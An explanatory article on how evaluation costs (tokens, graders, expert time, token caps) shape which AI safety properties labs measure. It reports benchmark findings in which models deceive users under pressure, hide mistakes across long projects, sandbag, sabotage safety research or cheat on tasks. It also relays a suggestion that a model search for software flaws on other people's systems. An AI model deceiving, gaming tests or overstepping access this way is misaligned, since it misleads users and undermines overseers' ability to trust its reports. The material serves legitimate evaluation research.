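# How the cost of running evaluations shapes which safety properties AI labs measure

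## What a safety evaluation is and what makes it expensive

A safety evaluation is a repeatable test of an AI model that yields a score or a finding about the harm the model could do or tends to do. Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, uses the results to help decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on, according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

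Testing takes money, computing time and expert labour, and some properties need far more of these than others. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer for next to nothing, while *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the price of thoroughly evaluating what AI systems can do at millions of dollars a year. Anyone planning tests on a fixed budget has to leave something untested.

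### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when a tester pushes it to do its best. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes propensity as what a model tends to do. Anthropic uses the term "safety eval" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Common usage also includes tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

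A tester can show that a model is capable of deception with a single convincing lie. Measuring its propensity to lie to people who have trusted it with a job is harder, because the tester needs to know how often it lies and under what circumstances. The model also has to behave as it would with a real customer, which is hard to ensure because it may recognise that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, against under 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it behaves in real use, and making the test more lifelike takes extra work.

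Researchers have so far mostly measured capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the lag in measuring propensities to the lack of a proper formal model for them, an explanation unrelated to cost.

### Four ways to test for deception

Suppose a lab wants to know whether its new model deceives users. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as a model misrepresenting the actual situation, in words or actions, to achieve a goal. In the paper's example, a tool reports that a file does not exist and the model tells the user that the download succeeded. The lab could look for such behaviour in at least four ways. For any of them, Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what the test measured and what claims that supports.

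The cheapest kind of evaluation uses multiple-choice questions. The lab describes a situation and offers a few possible actions. The grader, meaning whatever scores the answers, is a few lines of code that compare the model's choice with the answer key. Romero and colleagues released 8,376 such items covering 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism. Each item has one option that serves the stated objective, one that expresses the bias and one that is wrong for some unrelated reason. A language model wrote the items, which kept the writing cheap too. Each item also has a label giving the range of bias it should fit on a seven-point scale. A second model rated every item without seeing the labels, and the match was fairly loose: it reproduced the range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one point at both ends for 83.2%. Such a test shows only which action a model picks from a list,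 which may have little to do with whether the model would come up with a lie by itself halfway through a job.

A simulated conversation lets a lie build up over several turns in the model's own words. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), one model receives a task such as negotiating the price of an item, and another plays a naive listener that isn't told to suspect anything. A third model, called a judge model, then reads the conversation and scores it on several measures of deception. The lab has to pay for the output of all three models, and somebody has to check that the judge's scores are correct.

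An agentic evaluation gives the model tools, such as a computer or a browser, and lets it act over many steps. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop of actions is called the scaffold, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. DecepEval contains 1,532 agentic tasks in 28 professional domains. Each task has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive, or a conflict between goals. In one, an editor warns that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, classifies each rollout as deceptive or not. Volunteers rated 100 randomly chosen cases, five people per case, and their combined verdict matched the judge's 97% of the time, but 100 cases are too few to establish how reliable the judge is on any one kind of task.

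The paired versions double the number of rollouts but are worth the expense. On DecepEval's longest tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.09% of neutral rollouts and Claude Opus 5 in 58.29%. With the inducements added, Grok deceived more often than Claude, at 99.64% compared with 83.33%. A lab that ran only the neutral versions would have halved its spending but concluded that Grok was much more honest.

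The most expensive option is a project that runs for days, with experts reading the record afterwards. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a project. A "performer" model works through 14 consulting tasks for a startup, each depending on the ones before, and reports to a "supervisor" model that gives feedback and tracks its trust in the performer. Random events disrupt the work. For example, new data about a competitor might contradict the performer's earlier estimate and give it a reason to cover up the mistake. After the last task, an auditor model reads the entire history. Across 11 models, the researchers found "chains of deception", in which one misstatement leads to others and the pattern is visible only over the whole project. Some models that looked honest on short tests deceived substantially in this simulation.

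LH-Deception still saves money by using language models both to simulate the workplace and to review what happened in it. A fuller version would put the agent in a realistic computer environment for days and pay specialists to go through what it did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has built settings of roughly this type. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. A lab can only afford to have experts review a few projects, so it gets a well-supported account of what the model did in those cases but a poor estimate of how often the model behaves that way.

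Any of these can involve red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. For example, a red teamer would try to persuade the model to mislead a customer, changing approach each time it refused. A successful attempt proves that the failure can happen, but it is weak evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic has automated part of the search for failures. Its researchers think up scenarios, write them as simulated deployments, run them with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and then follow up by hand.

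### The cost formula

The same sum describes the price of all four tests:

**total cost = fixed costs + tasks × repeats × (tokens × price + environment + grading)**

*Fixed costs* are what the lab pays before it has a test it can trust. They cover building the tasks, measuring how people do on them (the human baseline) and reviewing the test for mistakes. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) lists the work involved: defining tasks that reflect expertise in the field, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims based on them. The baseline alone can be expensive. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, needed 71 attempts by human experts at tasks with an eight-hour limit, or up to 568 hours of skilled work.

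Skipping the review can leave errors that distort the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. A deception test can also give a misleading score if a task leaves the agent no honest way to finish, so DecepEval's builders checked that every task had one.

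*Tasks* is the number of different situations in the test, and *repeats* is how many times the model attempts each. Repeats matter because agents behave differently from one run to the next. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Because tasks and repeats multiply, the total number of runs grows quickly. DecepEval has 1,532 tasks in two versions, so testing nine models takes 27,576 rollouts with one attempt at each and 137,880 with five.

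*Tokens* are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for each one. The scaffold strongly affects how many tokens an agent uses. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. To control costs, testers set a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens an agent may read and write before the test stops.

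*Environment* is the cost of the machines and simulated surroundings the agent works in. It is zero for a multiple-choice question, but includes hours on specialised chips when the task is to train other models.

*Grading* is the cost of scoring each rollout. In Anthropic's comparison of graders, programs are fast and cheap, but they miss nuance and can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Judge models can handle open-ended work, but they cost more than programs and need to be calibrated against human graders. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive.

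| Test for deception | Tokens per attempt | Environment | Grading | Likely biggest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | One short answer | None | Program | Writing good items |
| Simulated conversation | Several turns from two models | None | Judge model | Tokens, and checking the judge |
| Agent task with tools | Many steps | Isolated workspace | Judge model | Tokens, multiplied by repeats |
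| Multi-day project | Days of steps | Realistic systems running for days | Experts | Building the setting and reading the record |

The cost of running and grading a single case is multiplied by the number of tasks and repeats, so a planner who replaces a grading program with an expert reader has to cut the number of cases to stay within the same budget. A lab pays the fixed costs of developing a test only once, which makes it comparatively cheap to run that test on the next model, but it has to pay them again for each new test. A tight budget therefore favours existing tests, independently of how easy they are to grade.

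Evaluations also take calendar time and expert attention, which don't fit neatly into the sum because money can only partly replace them. A lab can run a hundred three-day rollouts in parallel, but it still has to wait three days. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has examined the test in detail and read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did.

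Labs limit how much time researchers spend reading transcripts. When Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in its dangerous-capability tests, a judge model graded 1,000 transcripts and a researcher reviewed those it flagged, according to the system card as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. This is a sensible way to save researchers' time, but it means they don't read transcripts in which the judge misses the problem.

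Hiring more readers is not a quick fix either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Chiodo thinks giving auditors a million documents does not help them: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." That access presumably takes staff time away from preparing a model for release.

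### Who runs the tests

Labs test their own models. The outside groups that test them are government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profit evaluators such as METR, and academics, who built much of DecepEval and LH-Deception. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 evaluation reports from these outside groups between March 2023 and August 2026.

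Some external evaluators now have some inside access to AI labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

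Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money for evaluations before they run out of technical ability, whereas evaluation looks like a negligible expense for a lab that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. Cost could therefore explain why a university leaves some safety properties unmeasured without explaining why a lab does.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

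The hypothesis is that cheap automated graders lead labs to focus on measuring behaviour that is easy to score. A lab can run thousands of multiple-choice questions and simulated conversations for the price of having experts read through a few projects. If it spends its budget that way, its system card will mostly cover behaviour that shows up in short exchanges and won't include deception that takes a week to unfold.

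*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) makes a similar argument about draft US guidelines for automated testing. Testers who rely on a model's developer interface and focus on accuracy will not measure how consistently a deployed product answers, what sources it uses or whether its safety mechanisms work.

If the hypothesis is right, labs should start reporting on a property soon after testing for it becomes cheap. It would be in trouble if labs regularly skipped cheap tests, or paid for very expensive ones while leaving cheaper gaps open. There are four rival explanations, and more than one of them could be true at once:

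- Release schedules may be too short, since, as Krywko reports, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.
- Outside testers may have too little access, without which, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns, even evaluators working inside a lab may not achieve much.
- Commercial incentives may discourage companies from looking for bad news, and CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, cautions that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.
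- Nobody may yet know how to test for some risks, as Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues about whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

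## Pricing each kind of test

Asking a model a short question costs a fraction of a cent. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) sent eight models 16,564 short prompts, each asking for a decision, for a total of $5.35. That is about three hundredths of a cent per answer, though most of the models were small and cheap. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests also uses one prompt and one reply, so its price at the low end should be similar.

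Tests like this only get expensive in bulk. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, tested 30 models on a broad set of questions, with about 600,000 queries for a typical commercial model. Testing a commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926, but the $85 figure was for a code-writing model that received only a tenth as many queries as most of the others. A medical successor, *MedHELM* (2025), estimated a cost of $805 to $1,806 per model.

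Simulated conversations cost more per case. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests whether a model gives way to a user who keeps pressing an opinion. Its 228 five-turn conversations cost $45.59 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model under test, or 20 cents each. Across all 13 models tested, the model playing the user accounted for 67% of the cost. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, reports a cost of around $220 per provider.

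Agentic safety tests can be cheap too. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that order food, help in shops and book travel while an attacker tries to make them do something unsafe, such as paying from another person's account. The attacks succeeded 25% to 60% of the time, depending on the agent. The researchers ran about 1,000 rollouts for each of seven agents and estimated the total cost at $1,500 in API fees, which providers charge for using a model through its developer interface. The estimate is rough, since multiplying their token counts by their listed prices gives about $2,400, but even the higher figure is about 35 cents per rollout.

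*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public accounting of agent tests. Its 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine capability tests in areas such as coding and customer service. The team left out one combination, Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing test Online Mind2Web, because it would have cost an estimated $20,000. Cost clearly limited what was measured here, though the project was led by a university and not a lab.

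Prices from the second half of 2026 are similar. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, cost between $43 and $3,272 per model. *Video2World* (2026), in which coding agents turn videos into interactive simulations, cost about $14 per task with Claude Opus 5 and under $2 with the cheapest models. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), agents wrote 144 research reports for $30 to $307. For *EarlyEval* (2026), Shi, Sun and colleagues collected prices from June for a single scaffold running five tests. One of these tests, GAIA, has 165 questions that need web research and cost $122 to run with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5.

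### Tests that need experiments

Tests cost much more when an agent has to train models or run experiments. Labs have a safety reason to measure whether AI can do AI research, since it could speed up development until people can't check the results fast enough.

MLE-bench (2024) gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU, the type of chip that AI models run on, for each of 75 past data-science competitions. Hugging Face puts the cost of one full run at about $5,500, split roughly evenly between GPU time and tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview. RE-Bench gives an agent eight hours on one to six high-end GPUs for each of seven research tasks. Hugging Face puts one full run at $140 to $840 for the GPUs alone, so the total cost must be higher.

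*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. A 12-hour rollout with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400, so one rollout for each paper would cost about $8,000 in total before grading.

OpenAI also released a cheaper version of its PaperBench benchmark, in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it to see whether it reproduces the results. Starace and colleagues expected this to halve the cost of the rollouts. A lab that ran only the cheaper version would learn whether a model can write plausible research code, but not whether the experiments work. o1 scored 43.4% on the cheaper version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48).

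The table puts these tests in order of their typical price per case, where a case is one prompt, conversation or rollout.

| Test | Year of price | What the total covers | Total | Per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Paradox of Robustness* | 2026 | 16,564 one-turn prompts, eight models | $5.35 | $0.0003 |
| *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* | 2022 | One commercial model, all its queries | $85–$10,926 | $0.0003–$0.02 |
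| *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* | 2026 | 228 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 | $0.20 |
| Risky-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | 2026 | About 7,000 rollouts, seven agents | About $1,500 | $0.21 |
| *DRBench Pro* | 2026 | One agent, 144 reports | $30–$307 | $0.21–$2.13 |
| Nine agent tests, Kapoor and colleagues | 2025 | 21,730 rollouts, nine models | About $40,000 | $1.84 |
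| GAIA, Shi and colleagues | 2026 | One model, 165 tasks | $122–$1,305 | $0.74–$7.91 |
| *EarthVerse* | 2026 | One model, all tasks | $43–$3,272 | $0.11–$8.08 |
| *Video2World* | 2026 | Nine agents, 222 tasks each | About $9,700 | Under $2 to $14 |
| RE-Bench, Hugging Face | 2026 | Seven tasks, GPUs only | $140–$840 | $20–$120 |
| MLE-bench, Hugging Face | 2026 | 75 competitions, one attempt each | About $5,500 | $73 |
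| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | 2025 | 20 papers, one rollout each | About $8,000 | $400 |

The most expensive case costs more than a million times as much as the cheapest. Most of these are the prices outsiders pay, though. A lab testing its own model pays for the chips rather than the list price, so it presumably pays less.

### Why two runs of the same test can differ a hundredfold

Some of the difference comes from the price of the model. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on finance work for construction firms, isolates this effect by pricing the same number of tokens on different models. The run costs $0.78 to $2.98 on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and about $57 at the list price of Claude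 Opus 4.8.

The number of tokens grows faster than the number of steps. A typical scaffold sends the model the whole record of the job again at every step, which is why about 97% of the tokens in CFAgentBench are input. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 20-step rollout uses 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 input tokens, while a 200-step rollout uses 20.1 million, almost a hundred times as many for ten times the steps. Providers discount text that the model has already read, which offsets much of the added cost, but long rollouts still use a very large number of tokens. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents operate computers, the average attempt used between 23 million and 259 million input tokens, depending on the model and the operating system.

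A token budget caps the cost of a test, and the choice of scaffold also affects the cost. *ReFigBench* (2026) had agents redraw scientific figures as editable slides, and a more elaborate workflow raised the cost by a factor of 1.4 to 3.5.

These factors multiply each other. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the live version of the project by Kapoor and colleagues, lists a run of SciCode, a scientific programming test, at $1.74 for o4-mini in a simple scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 with tools cost $625.13, about 360 times as much, and solved 7.7% of the problems, compared with 9.2% for o4-mini.

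A high token price doesn't always lead to a high bill, since some models need fewer tokens. In RecreationWorld's estimates, GPT-6 Astra was cheaper to run than Claude Opus 5 on every platform despite its higher token price.

### Why spending more often buys no better score

SciCode fits a wider pattern in which extra spending often doesn't raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues compared runs with lower and higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think for longer before it acts. Higher effort gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, and the cheaper one scored two percentage points higher. ReFigBench's elaborate workflow raised the score significantly in only one of five configurations.

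An agent can keep running up costs after it stops making progress. In PaperBench, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour of a 36-hour run. In Video2World, Kimi K3 took the most time per task, 82 minutes on average, with no matching advantage in score. Faults in the test can also waste money. On three of their tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had hit an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A stronger model can't always get round these obstacles.

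However, on six of the nine tests that Kapoor and colleagues ran, models that used more tokens tended to score higher. In EarthVerse, the most expensive model also came first, but GPT-5.6 Terra got about 98% of GPT-5.6 Sol's score for 44% of the cost. Spending more helps when it buys a stronger model or useful extra work, but it's hard to know beforehand whether it will. A large bill is therefore poor evidence that a safety test pushed the model to its limit.

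### Costs that an API bill hides

Some of the largest costs are in people's time. METR, for example, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind each measurement:

1. Staff set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model this includes security controls and fixing problems with an unfamiliar interface.
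2. They try to bring out the model's full ability on a small set of practice tasks, a step called elicitation. They choose a scaffold and adjust it until the model no longer fails for irrelevant reasons.
3. They launch six runs of every task in a separate, larger set, or about 1,000 runs in total.
4. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and repair tasks that turn out to be faulty.
5. They look for cheating, where an agent gets the points without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores.
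6. They check that the model had a large enough token budget, then calculate the time horizon.

The runs for a METR time-horizon measurement should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases entirely. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A bigger token budget would do little about this, but more staff might help.

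METR also has to know how long its tasks take people, so it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that the experts who set the human baseline for RE-Bench could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. METR's page gives no pay rate, but at an assumed $100 an hour, the RE-Bench experts' work (568 hours at most) would have cost up to about $57,000, many times the GPU bill for running a model on the same tasks once.

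For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Writing the scoring criteria with one of the paper's original authors took several weeks per paper. DRBench Pro used Claude Opus 4.8 to do the equivalent work much more cheaply. Its 144 cases cost $1,611 in model calls, or about $11 each, excluding the many candidate cases that were discarded. This approach saves weeks of expert time but gives less assurance that the criteria reward the right things.

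Some tests require expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. The harder version would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about the flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. When an AI company heard this concern, it suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would avoid the purchase by moving the test onto other people's systems.

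Time and access limit testing too, regardless of price. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model before release where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a cap on usage. Starace and colleagues couldn't finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PaperBench because of Anthropic's rate limits.

### Dividing $100,000

Suppose a planner has $100,000 to test one model and splits the money equally among a one-turn refusal test, a simulated-conversation test and an agentic test. Suppose too that the model costs the same as Claude Opus 4.6 in all three, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

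If a refusal test has a 300-token prompt and a 500-token reply, it costs 1.4 cents, or about 1.5 cents with a cheap judge model to decide whether the reply was a refusal. The sycophancy test above costs 20 cents per conversation. A Risky-Bench rollout uses roughly 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, which would cost $0.50 + $1.25 = $1.75, excluding the simulated user and the judge.

| Test | Price per case | Cases for $33,333 |
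|---|---|---|
| One-turn refusal test | $0.015 | About 2.2 million |
| Simulated conversation | $0.20 | About 167,000 |
| Agentic test, about 20 turns | $1.75 | About 19,000 |

An equal split makes little sense, because nobody could write 2.2 million refusal prompts that differ in any useful way. The planner could instead buy 20,000 refusal prompts for $300 and 10,000 conversations for $2,000. The remaining $97,700 would pay for about 56,000 agent rollouts. A lab can easily afford the API fees for a short agentic test, so those fees are a weak excuse for skipping it.

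Tests cost more when people have to check the results. Zheng and colleagues' annotators spent about 45 hours on 1,750 rollouts, or a minute and a half each. At an assumed $60 an hour, this adds $1.54 per rollout and reduces the number the planner can afford to about 30,000. Reading them all would take around 760 hours, nearly five months of full-time work for one person, so the planner would probably check a sample and rely on the judge model for the rest.

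Longer tasks use up the money much faster. At Video2World's $14 per task, $97,700 buys about 7,000 rollouts with no human checking. At PaperBench's $400 per task, it buys 244, enough to attempt each of the 20 papers 12 times. Each flaw in Canal's cybersecurity test costs $50,000, so a planner who chose it as the agentic test could afford only one flaw and would have to build the whole test around it.

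## Setting the compute limit for agent tests

A planner has to decide when to stop each agent rollout. The usual limit is a token budget, though some testers cap steps, hours or dollars instead. If the limit is too low, the model fails tasks it could have finished, and the lab may overestimate how safe the model is.

### What a capped rollout can tell a tester

The scaffold ends the rollout when the agent has used up its token budget, and an unfinished task counts as a failure. Because the model rereads the whole record at every step, the number of steps grows more slowly than the budget. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 2.5 million tokens last for about 70 steps and 50 million for about 315, so twenty times the budget allows only four and a half times as many steps. Compaction, in which the model replaces older parts of the record with a summary, lets the agent take more steps on the same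 budget. With a short summary each time the record reaches 130,000 tokens, 50 million tokens would last for about 770 steps.

A score measured under a token cap is a lower bound on an agent's ability. An agent that needs 3 million tokens to solve a task passes under any higher cap and fails under any lower one, so raising the cap never lowers the share of tasks it solves. If the score is still rising at the cap, the tester doesn't know how much more the model could do. But a cap could raise or lower the measured rate of a propensity such as deception, because a longer rollout gives a model more chances to deceive a user and also more chances to admit it.

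### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the compute limit affects results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public benchmarks. They added earlier results from two of AISI's cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models. On the public benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

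The table compares the usual token budget with the highest one the researchers tried. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget | Average gain above the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
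| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Cyber CTFs (short hacking tasks) | 71 | 2.5 million, AISI's earlier cap | 50 million | Still rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | Still rising for three of five models |

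The cybersecurity results matter most for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports that for about 8% of the short hacking tasks (which would be about six in a suite of 71), agents succeeded only with a budget above 10 million tokens. Some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. The Last Ones asks an agent to steal data from a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, and AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

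AISI also estimated time horizons like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the current frontier from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though, because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the suite, which AISI lists as 12 hours. METR's tasks have a similar limit at about 16 hours.

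The public benchmark evidence is more mixed than AISI's summary suggests. The summary reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But some published tests already allow more than 7 million, and raising the budget beyond the top of the usual range adds almost nothing. The FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since a task counted as solved if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it wasn't. That kind of feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but less so for someone asking an open-ended expert question.

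On HealthBench, the clearest counterexample, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues add that the judge model or the scaffold may have hidden some improvement. Still, a planner can reasonably keep budgets small for tests of conversational advice and save the money for testing agents that can check their own work.

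Labs can afford large token budgets, at least on short hacking tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, rollouts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, so cost is a poor reason for a lab to use a 2.5-million-token cap.

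### Why one cap for every task cuts off the longest first

For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, so a single cap that allows a full attempt at short tasks can cut off long ones. Every model that completed The Last Ones needed at least 12 times as many tokens as a 2.5-million-token cap would allow. Testers would also look to long tasks for the most dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a whole attack without help.

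Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes giving an agent enough compute for a longer task from making it think harder about each step. This difference helps explain why Kapoor and colleagues often saw no benefit from higher reasoning effort while AISI saw large benefits from higher compute caps.

As models improve, the time a task takes a person can also become a less reliable guide to how many tokens a model needs. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

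To set a cap, a planner needs to know how fast the token requirement grows. AISI describes a power law, which in its simplest form would be:

**tokens = a × (human time)^b**

AISI gives an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 and says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. These statements are inconsistent if the exponent is *b* in this formula. An agent that needs 5,000 tokens for the one-minute task would need 300,000 for the hour-long task, which is 60 times as long, if *b* = 1, and only 88,000 if *b* = 0.7.

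AISI may instead have fitted human time as a power of tokens, in which case *b* would be between 1 and 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). The table shows the results for each possibility, assuming the same starting point of 5,000 tokens and a 40-hour working week.

| Human time | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.43 | AISI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Thousands |
| 1 hour | 88,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 million | Millions |
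| 20 hours | 700,000 | 6 million | 125 million | At least 30 million (The Last Ones) |
| 1 week | 1.2 million | 12 million | 340 million | Billions |

The reversed reading fits better, though even 340 million falls short of billions. The direction remains uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues don't report the fit and AISI lists the work behind it as forthcoming. Evidence from mathematics points the other way. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens models use per correct answer with the time fast human solvers take on a set of programming puzzles, and found that most exponents were below 1.

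The difference matters for a budget. A full-length rollout in AISI's study with Irregular cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. At that rate, one attempt at a week-long task would cost about $14 if it took 12 million tokens, $400 if it took 340 million and $1,200 if it took a billion. The last figure is plausible, since AISI says that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. That work was part of MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. A planner would do better to run a few long tasks with a very high cap and measure how many tokens they use than to rely on the formula.

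### One long attempt or several short ones

A planner can spend 50 million tokens on one rollout or on ten rollouts of 5 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalysing their results, counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget ten ways raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where an answer succeeded if it scored above the median. It added only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and about 6 on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with the split budget.

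Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. The number of tokens an agent needs for a particular task varies little between successful attempts, so if a task takes about 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 3 million each are unlikely to solve it. Short attempts suit questions that a model might get right on another try, but they will miss long attacks however many attempts the lab runs.

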